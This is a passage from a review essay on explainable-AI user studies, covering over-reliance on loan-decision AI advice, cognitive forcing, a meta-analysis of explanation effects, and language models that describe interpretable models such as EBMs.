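But the RSR of 0.11 may overstate how badly the agent affected people. By a rough calculation from the group averages, the agent's users initially disagreed with the AI in only two or three of their ten cases, and the AI was right in some of these. Many users may never have made a correct first choice that the AI disagreed with. If the researchers scored these users as zero, the average would be low even without any over-reliance.

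The control group's figures fit this suspicion. Its members switched to correct advice 35 percent of the time and to wrong advice 43 percent of the time, yet they switched in only 31 percent of all disagreements. In a yes-or-no decision, every disagreement involves either correct or wrong advice, so the overall figure should normally lie between the other two. Averaging over people with different numbers of disagreements could also explain the mismatch. The overall increase in switching is better evidence that the interfaces made people rely on the AI more, because it is based on every disagreement.

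### Better understanding and trust?

He and colleagues found no significant difference between the chatbot and the dashboard on any measure of understanding, and they report no support for their hypothesis that the chatbot would do better. They still write in their abstract that the chatbot can bring better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, which their tests don't support.

Three questionnaire scales measured trust. People with the dashboard or either scripted chatbot scored higher than the control group on the scale for how understandable and predictable they found the system. The chatbots' advantage over the dashboard on this scale was marginal and not significant. The groups did not differ significantly on the other two scales, which covered reliability and general trust.

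The group with the language-model agent tended to report less trust than the other interface groups, even though it kept correct choices least often, so a bank that used trust ratings to look for over-reliance could easily miss it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* contains a similar warning. The moderate positive correlation mentioned earlier, between reported reliance and how often people followed the advice, held only across the experiment as a whole. Within each explanation condition, the correlation was negative (r = −0.35 in two conditions and −0.17, not significant, in the third), so people who reported more reliance tended to follow the advice less.

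He and colleagues suspect that the interfaces gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning they thought they understood the system better than they did. In the experiment, people who felt they understood the system better, or trusted it more, also over-relied on it more. That is compatible with this illusion, but the experiment did not test for it directly.

A simpler explanation is that all the interfaces gave reasons for the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. Someone who reads that the AI refused a loan because of a poor credit history still doesn't know whether the applicant would have repaid it. Reading such reasons for an hour could make the AI's position more convincing, even if no one felt they understood it deeply.

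### The drone study's repeated numbers

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) seems to confirm these results in a very different setting. In its experiment, 57 people with some experience of AI checked 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The AI was right about 14 and wrong about six. One group got no explanation, another used a dashboard, and a third talked to a language model that could run the same explanation methods.

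However, their results table almost exactly repeats the figures that He and colleagues published for the control group, the dashboard and the language-model agent. Thirteen of the 15 group averages and all 15 standard deviations are the same. Only the accuracy figures for the dashboard and the conversation differ, at 74 and 71 percent. All five test statistics also match to two decimal places, even though He and colleagues calculated theirs from five groups and 306 people.

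Two independent experiments could not plausibly produce this, so the reliance and accuracy results should not count as a replication. Nguyen and colleagues also report ratings that do not appear in the loan study. Participants rated the conversation slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness (4.10 vs. 3.90) and trust (4.23 vs. 4.20). With 19 people per group, differences this small mean very little, even if the ratings are sound.

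### Adding a written explanation

Language models can also raise trust by explaining a chart. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven visual explanations of AI predictions, such as a chart of the factors behind a patient's risk of dying. Each person saw all seven with and without a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, and half saw the versions with text first.

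With the texts, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose in all seven scenarios, and people with the least experience of such charts gained most. Almost all of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in perceived understanding. But participants gave the two ratings together, so the association may partly reflect a better overall impression of the page.

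The ratings changed substantially, but nobody had to predict what the models would do or decide whether to follow them. The study cannot show whether people understood the models better, or whether their trust fell when a prediction was wrong.

The texts also covered the charts' benefits, because the researchers had instructed the language model to say how each chart helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. In the text about faulty circuit boards, participants read that this kind of heatmap had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. That is a good reason to trust the system, but someone could accept it without understanding the heatmap. A text without such claims might have raised trust less.

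Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but Truss and colleagues found similar results when they analysed these 75 alone.

### Telling users about the limits

An honest designer can also try to reduce excessive trust by telling users what the model is bad at. Ventura and colleagues tested this with 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI's predictions about 15 pictures of skin lesions. Participants saw the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable its prediction was likely to be, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

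The groups differed only in their introduction to the system. The first saw no example predictions. The second saw examples in which the AI was confident, the third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

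Only this last introduction had much effect. Compared with the group that saw no examples, it changed people's trust in individual predictions and brought that trust closer to some measures of the AI's performance but not others. After the researchers adjusted for how trusting people had been beforehand, it had no reliable effect on their answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system. Whether the examples showed a confident or an unconfident AI made no difference.

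Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. The researchers did not reveal the true diagnoses, so participants could only guess which predictions had been wrong.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the pictures people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of pictures, and the set accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between trust and the AI's performance. The introduction accounted for about another 3 percent.

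But this difference comes partly from how calibration is measured. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70, people whose AI was right 70 percent of the time would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose AI was right half the time would be off by 20, even if no one had noticed the difference. In the trust ratings themselves, the sets accounted for only 6.4 percent of the variation, and the introductions added 5.4 percent. People probably did react to what they saw, but much less than the 31 percent suggests.

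A bank could easily put a warning like this on the first screen of a walkthrough, such as a note that its model was trained on data from very few applicants with a debt ratio above 80 percent. The skin-lesion experiment gives some reason to expect that the warning would change officers' trust. The experiment did not test whether people rejected more wrong predictions after a warning, because participants rated the AI's output without making their own diagnoses.

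### Can people trust a readable model too much?

The loan experiment used a black-box AI in every group, so it did not test the effect of a readable model. Other experiments used the same simple model throughout and either showed or hid its calculation. Seeing the calculation did not make laypeople trust the admissions model more, or follow the apartment-price model more closely on ordinary apartments.

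Data scientists might be expected to use a readable model more critically. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists as they examined a model that predicted whether someone earned over $50,000. They used either a GAM with its curves or SHAP, a popular feature attribution method, which explained a black-box LightGBM model. The two models were about equally accurate.

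The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at work. They had planted mistakes in the data, for example by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 questioned the jump, and on average participants noticed 2.5 of six problems. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One who used the GAM said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

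The curve accurately showed that the model treated 38-year-olds differently. The participant took this exact description of the model as a good reason to believe what the model had learned. Other participants trusted the software because it was public and widely used. One said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another, who had not fully understood the scores, accepted them partly because the tool was popular.

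Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists, showing some of them ordinary charts and others charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People with the GAM read the charts more accurately than people with SHAP, found them less demanding, and were more confident that they understood them. They also doubted the model more than the SHAP users did when the labels were wrong.

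This study is some of the best evidence for the readable model, but the GAM and SHAP groups saw different charts as well as different models, so clearer charts might explain the difference.

Participants understood little, even with the GAM. Across both tools, fewer than 6 percent could accurately say what the scores on any of the charts meant, and about half did not understand them at all. Few mentioned any suspicions, and about two thirds rated the model as ready to use, with no significant difference between the tools. People who had more experience of machine learning, and those who read the charts better, were less willing to use the model.

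There is little newer evidence on whether experts do better with readable models. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which machine-learning practitioners and laypeople misused explanation tools or trusted them too much. Experts in the task itself may fare differently. Truss and colleagues cite the earlier study in which heatmaps improved people's work in factory inspection and medical imaging. An inspector can check the marked part of a circuit board for damage, but a data scientist has no such direct way to check a jump in an income curve.

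### How much do explanations help on average?

Meta-analyses estimate the effect of explanations on performance more reliably than single experiments, which can give unusually good or bad results. Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies of yes-or-no decisions in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. AI advice with explanations improved people's performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no AI, but by only 0.09 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16) compared with the same kind of advice without explanations.

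In the loan experiment, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so for people like those participants, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would mean about one more correct decision in every hundred, and an effect of 0.52 would mean about six more. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's advice.

Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from an unclear method of assigning people to groups or from selective reporting. Explanations improved performance by 0.28 standard deviations in high-risk studies but by only 0.05 in low-risk ones, which was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06).

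The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02. Results varied moderately between studies, mostly because of five unusual comparisons. When Haag left them out, the average was 0.10 and the remaining results were fairly consistent. So explanations can noticeably help or harm accuracy in a particular setting, but they usually change it very little.

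These averages are weak evidence about inherently interpretable models, because most of the studies used post-hoc explanations. Haag suggests that future research compare the two. The meta-analysis also covers only accuracy, so it cannot show how people reached their decisions. In the loan experiment, people relied on the AI much more, but accuracy hardly changed. Averaging accuracy across such studies would hide the increase in over-reliance.

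Atf and Lewis's correlation for trust can't be compared directly with Haag's figures because it is on a different scale and comes from different studies. Still, anyone who introduces explanations shouldn't assume that an increase in trust means decisions have improved.

### Making users think first

If explanations make users accept AI advice too easily, designers can add steps that make them think first. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. Doctors and pilots use checklists, for example, and some hospitals require doctors to give an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. An AI system may require users to commit to an answer before they see the advice, or it may withhold some of the information.

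Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than simply showing explanations did. But they also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) likewise notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

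In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, much as the argument graphs for verbal puzzles did. Those most likely to accept advice without thinking may therefore benefit least. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. In that experiment, three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy thinking hard.

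The loan experiment is another reason for caution. Everyone in it had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, a common form of cognitive forcing, yet people with explanations still relied on the AI too much. Deciding first was not enough to cancel out the effect of the explanations. It may still have reduced over-reliance, but the experiment couldn't test this because no group saw the advice straight away.

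Forcing people to think can also make them reject good advice. Take the loan officer from the earlier example, who disagrees with the model in 30 of 100 applications. The model is right in 20 of these and the officer in 10. With a RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.4, the officer gets

20 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 16

of the 30 right. Suppose a new interface makes the officer more sceptical, so that RSR rises to 0.7 but RAIR falls to 0.45. The result is

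20 × 0.45 + 10 × 0.7 = 16

again. The officer accepts half as much wrong advice as before but makes just as many mistakes overall, and probably takes longer. When the model is right in most disagreements, even a small drop in the use of correct advice can wipe out a large reduction in over-reliance.

An alternative is to make the advice easier to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, even if they could not have solved it. In another study that *AI Watchdog* cites, showing people part of a solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more.

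Loan decisions are much harder to check this way. An officer can confirm that the bank's formula gives an applicant 20 points, or try a different debt ratio in a walkthrough, but neither shows whether the applicant would repay the loan. The officer still has to judge that separately, which takes about as much work as deciding without the AI.

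## What happens when the two are combined?

A bank that uses the loan rule can still guide applicants through it. The rule gives an exact account of the decision, and the interface orders that account, highlights what matters to the applicant and offers help. In the admissions experiment, the group that could both see and explore the calculation scored highest, although its page offered no guidance.

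Building the five loan screens on the actual rule avoids some problems that a walkthrough of a black box can have. The 15 points shown for the missed payment are the points the bank deducted, and the slider recalculates the same sum the bank uses. A final screen can also print the whole rule, so an applicant can check whether the walkthrough left something out, such as the three points for each year in the job.

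The interface can also correct misreadings of a formula or chart. *Explanation Navigator* describes a chat assistant that does this for applicants' predicted scores. If a user draws a conclusion that the explanation on the screen does not support, the assistant keeps that explanation in view, adds a second one that answers the question, and explains the difference. For example, if a user concluded from a feature importance chart that more debt helps, the assistant could show the curve for debt beside it.

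### Plans that fit the applicant

*GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) is an early system of this kind. It gives refused loan applicants counterfactual explanations of decisions made by an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). Applicants can say how hard each input would be for them to change, set limits on it, and ask for new plans. They can also try other values and immediately see how the decision would change.

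Because the model is a sum, each possible change to an input has a known gain in points. The method also gives each change a difficulty score. The program picks at most one change per input, so that the gains cover the shortfall with the lowest total difficulty. Extra terms account for interactions. The earlier plan for the loan applicant, a debt ratio of 25 percent and five more years in the job, gains 6 + 15 = 21 points, enough to cover the shortfall of 20. An applicant who could not wait five years might get a plan with a debt ratio of 10 percent and another 10,000 of income, which gains 15 + 5 = 20.

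Wang and colleagues tested the tool on 41 online workers who pretended they had been refused a loan. Thirty-three chose a plan that reflected their own preferences, and eight chose one of the standard plans. They disagreed about which changes were realistic. Six of the chosen plans treated the loan amount as very easy to change, while nine treated it as impossible. A fixed walkthrough that recommended a smaller loan to everyone would have been useless to some participants.

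Seven participants also reported suggestions that made no sense, such as borrowing $13 more to get approval. These suggestions came from real bumps in the model's curves, which a developer could find and correct. The study had no comparison group and did not test understanding, so it shows that people can use such a tool but not that they learn more from it than from the curves alone.

### A general rule with a few exceptions

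Another way to combine the routes is to design the explanation itself so that people can learn it in stages. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, start with a weighted sum for typical cases and add corrections for special ones:

typical case: estimate = Σ w_r × x_r

special case: estimate = Σ (w_r + Δw_r) × x_r

Here x_r is the value of input r, w_r is its general weight and Δw_r is the correction. A constant is part of each sum and can have a correction too. The program tries different ways of splitting the cases in two, with a simple condition on one input, and treats the larger group as typical. It then looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

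Σ (estimate − AI's prediction)² + λ × Σ |Δw_r|

The first part penalises estimates that differ from the AI's prediction. The second penalises corrections, so most stay at or near zero unless they greatly improve the estimates. A larger λ means fewer exceptions to remember but a less faithful explanation.

In their example about house prices, living area is worth $95,000 per 1,000 square feet, plus another $120,000 per 1,000 square feet in houses of at least 2,500 square feet. Living area therefore adds 2 × $95,000 = $190,000 to the price of a 2,000-square-foot house and 3 × ($95,000 + $120,000) = $645,000 to the price of a 3,000-square-foot house.

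For example, the bank's secret rule from earlier deducts 5 points per missed payment, or 15 if the debt ratio is above 30 percent. Writing this as two separate rules would take ten numbers, a starting score and four weights for each rule. Writing it as a general rule with an exception takes six, the general rule's five numbers plus one correction of 10 more points off per missed payment if the debt ratio is above 30 percent.

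Bo and colleagues compared this format with three others. A global explanation uses one weighted sum for all houses. A subglobal explanation uses the same two groups of houses but gives each its own sum, and a local explanation uses LIME to fit a new sum around each house. In the main study, all four explained a random forest, so they were post-hoc explanations of a black box. The researchers also trained all but the local explanation directly on real house prices, so the explanation itself was the model. The table gives the average errors in dollars.

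| | Difference from the forest's price | Error when predicting real prices |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 68,400 | 145,100 |
| Subglobal | 48,500 | 138,100 |
| Incremental | 53,800 | 139,800 |
| Local | 32,400 | not tested |
| Random forest | 0 | 132,500 |

As a standalone model, the incremental version was only about 6 percent less accurate than the forest at predictions about houses. But on heart disease data, it classified 71 percent of patients correctly, compared with 85 percent for the forest. A hospital would probably not accept that loss of accuracy to get a shorter rule.

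The user study tested only explanations of the forest. Each of 160 participants saw one format and worked through 30 houses. For each house, they estimated the AI's price first without the explanation and then with it, before seeing the right answer. Another 336 people had failed the screening questions, so the results apply to the roughly one-third of people who could read the explanations properly.

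Without the explanation in view, people who had learned from global explanations were off by $270,100 on average, while the other three groups were off by $172,600. The average house cost about $590,000, so even the better groups were far from accurate. For large houses, people with incremental or subglobal explanations did better than people with local ones. The size of that advantage is unclear because the paper's averages do not match the difference it reports.

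Incremental explanations were quicker to use than subglobal ones but did not lead to better understanding. People with incremental or global explanations took about 47 seconds per estimate, compared with 56 seconds for the other two groups. Speed is a benefit, but a smaller one than the "memorable understanding" in the paper's title.

The evidence on memory is weaker still. The explanation format made little difference to how well participants recalled most of the weights. Participants with incremental explanations did recall the constant better than those with global or local ones, but not significantly better than those with subglobal ones. The constant is also the least useful number to remember, since it doesn't show how any feature of a house affects its price. The study tested explanations with a two-part structure, but participants got a random selection of large and small houses,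 so it remains unclear whether teaching the general rule first and the exceptions later would work better.

### The bike-rental experiment

Kruschel and colleagues tested the effect of helping users understand a model that was actually readable. Their 42 participants had at least a year of work experience and made decisions in fields such as marketing or operations. All of them used the same deliberately flawed EBM to predict hourly bike rentals and saw the same plots of its curves.

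After the tutorial, participants learned that the model was imperfect and practised on 16 cases, eight that it predicted well and eight that it predicted badly. For each case, they saw the model's prediction and the plots, made their own prediction, and found out how many bikes people had rented. During practice, one group could ask questions of a language-model assistant that had access to the EBM. The other could open a panel of written questions and answers, based on what people had asked in a trial run.

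The researchers then removed the help and the feedback. Participants predicted rentals for new cases, with a bonus of up to £8 for accuracy, and answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it went wrong. This is a good design because participants couldn't get the answers by asking the assistant.

| | Language-model assistant | Written guidance | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
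| Questions about the model correct | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about its errors correct | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model alone |

Both groups predicted rentals better than the model did, but none of the differences between them was significant. The written guidance worked about as well as the assistant and is much cheaper to provide.

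Kruschel and colleagues are too confident when they write that they would not expect this to change much with many more participants, because the differences were so small. By a rough calculation from their test results, the assistant could have lowered the average error by about 10 rentals or raised it by about 15, compared with the written guidance. Participants beat the model by only about 21 rentals, so a difference of 10 would matter.

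Every participant had access to one of the two kinds of help, so the study cannot show whether either was useful. People might have done just as well with the plots alone. They might even have managed without the plots, since they knew from experience that few people cycle in a storm and had seen the real number of rentals in 16 practice cases. The study also had no black-box group, so it does not show whether the readable model helped. The researchers plan a larger study with both missing groups.

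They also suggest that the EBM's plots may have explained the model well enough to make further help unnecessary. This is unlikely, because participants still got about half the questions about the model wrong. The researchers also observed that people made little use of the help, which is a more likely reason. The quality of the assistant may matter as well. *SimXAI* (2026) found that replacing the conversational part of TalkToModel raised users' share of correct answers to 84 percent over 30 sessions. However, those questions were about getting information from the system, which is easier than remembering afterwards how a model works.

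### A chatbot for a decision tree

In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard for a decision tree that predicts heart disease. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five, mainly because their answers showed signs of AI assistance. The remaining five are too few to support conclusions about other users.

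All five participants used both interfaces, with different patients. With either one, they could all find a patient's prediction and say what changing one value would do to it. When asked what had contributed most to a particular patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the chatbot. With the dashboard, all five instead named the input that mattered most to the model overall, because the charts for one patient and for the whole model were next to each other. Participants found the chatbot easier and clearer but did not trust it more, and the three the researchers interviewed wanted a single tool with both.

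Each path through the tree had at most four questions, so an interface could have shown the patient's path. This would have shown exactly which answers led to the prediction, though it would not have ranked them. Both interfaces instead used feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and what-if questions. Barbu and colleagues wanted methods that would also work on a black box, and they chose a readable model so that they could informally check whether the post-hoc explanations were plausible. This design suits their purpose, but it provides little evidence about the benefits of a readable model.

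Adding a chatbot to a readable model can keep users from noticing the model. When asked to describe the model that made the predictions, one participant named the language model running the chat, "gemini 3.1 flash lite", instead of the tree. Someone who makes this mistake cannot judge the prediction sensibly, because they may trust or distrust it for reasons unrelated to the tree.

### Letting a language model describe the curves

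A language model can also describe the readable model's own curves. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) did this with an EBM that predicted deaths from pneumonia. They turned each curve into a list of ranges and values and had GPT-4 describe the curves one at a time, because the whole model was too long to give GPT-4 all at once. They then had it combine the descriptions into a summary.

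In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) measured how well GPT-4 read such curves. It read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. To test whether it was describing the curves or repeating what it had learned in training, they swapped the values for men and women in a model of who survived the *Titanic*. GPT-4 then reported that being male improved the chance of survival and called this surprising. This is encouraging, but they tried only a couple of such changes and say that nothing guarantees a truthful answer.

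An exact curve can still lead to a badly wrong explanation, as an example from the pneumonia study shows. When asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old patient, GPT-4 found the right value on the age curve, 0.29, and converted it into a 57.2 percent chance of dying. But 0.29 is only what age adds to the log-odds, and the calculation left out the model's constant, which represents the average patient. If the average patient's risk were 10 percent, adding 0.29 to the log-odds would raise it to about 13 percent. Lengerich and colleagues call GPT-4's answer correct, so even people who build these models can miss such an error.

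Automatic checks could catch it. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes a check in which the average prediction, the contributions that the text mentions and a remainder must add up to the stated prediction. Every number in the text must also come from that calculation, which would rule out the 57.2 percent. For the original loan applicant, measured against the bank's average applicant, a text that mentions only the missed payment and the debt would have to satisfy

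36 − 9 − 3 − 4 = 20

where the last 4 points are the remainder, for income and years in the job. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) adds a check for claims about behaviour. Before the user sees the text, the system queries the model and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. If a draft told the applicant that a clean payment record would be enough, the system could run that case, get 35 points and reject the claim.

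Both papers apply their checks to black boxes, but the arithmetic check is more valuable with a readable model, because it then compares the text with the model's own calculation. A text that passes has the right numbers but may still suggest false reasons for them. When the pneumonia model gave a lower risk to patients with very high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, GPT-4 suggested that such patients might get more aggressive treatment, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the curve.

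Newer language models depend much less on a readable structure. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had GPT-6 Astra examine 32 models of stroke outcomes, including EBMs and neural networks, by asking only for their predictions. From these it wrote formulas that imitated the models and explained, on average, 99 percent of the variation in the EBMs' predictions and 94 percent in the neural networks'. In 69 of 72 attempts, it also found the flaw that the researchers had planted.

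This weakens one argument for combining the routes, because a language model that can query a black box freely can describe it quite faithfully. But its formulas were still approximations, and they typically had 128 terms, far too many for a patient or a loan applicant to use. GPT-6 Astra also reported far more problems than had been planted, about 22 per attempt for the EBMs. Across all the models, 60 percent of the reports that Liu and Yang could check failed their test, mostly because the problem was present but too small to count. In 15 percent of those they checked, they could not find the problem at all. They recommend that a program check each report before a person reads it.

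### What the extra layer costs

The most obvious drawback is the time users need. People took about nine minutes to find a satisfactory plan in GAM Coach, after a three-minute tutorial video that some said they would have struggled without. A refused applicant may well think nine minutes worthwhile, but at that rate a loan officer would need more than seven hours to review fifty applications.

Upkeep is easier to overlook. If the bank raised its threshold from 40 points to 45, a clean record and a debt ratio of 25 percent would no longer lead to approval. A slider connected to the rule would show this immediately, but the sentences around it and the quiz answers would be wrong until someone rewrote them. Interfaces also need changes for each place that uses them. In the heart-disease study, a participant from Estonia pointed out that doctors there measure cholesterol in different units, and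 that family doctors do not have one of the tree's inputs.

The interface can introduce errors even when the model is exact. Barbu and colleagues prevented one kind by never letting the language model see results. It only chose which function to run, and fixed templates displayed the output, so it could not misreport a number. It could still choose the wrong function or the wrong patient. In a test of 343 requests, the best of six language models made the right choice 90 percent of the time, and the one used in the user study did so 87 percent of the time. When a user did not say which patient they meant, some of the models picked patient 0 or 1 without saying so. Similarly, a loan officer who asked such a chatbot "Why did we refuse this application?" could get an accurate explanation of the wrong application.
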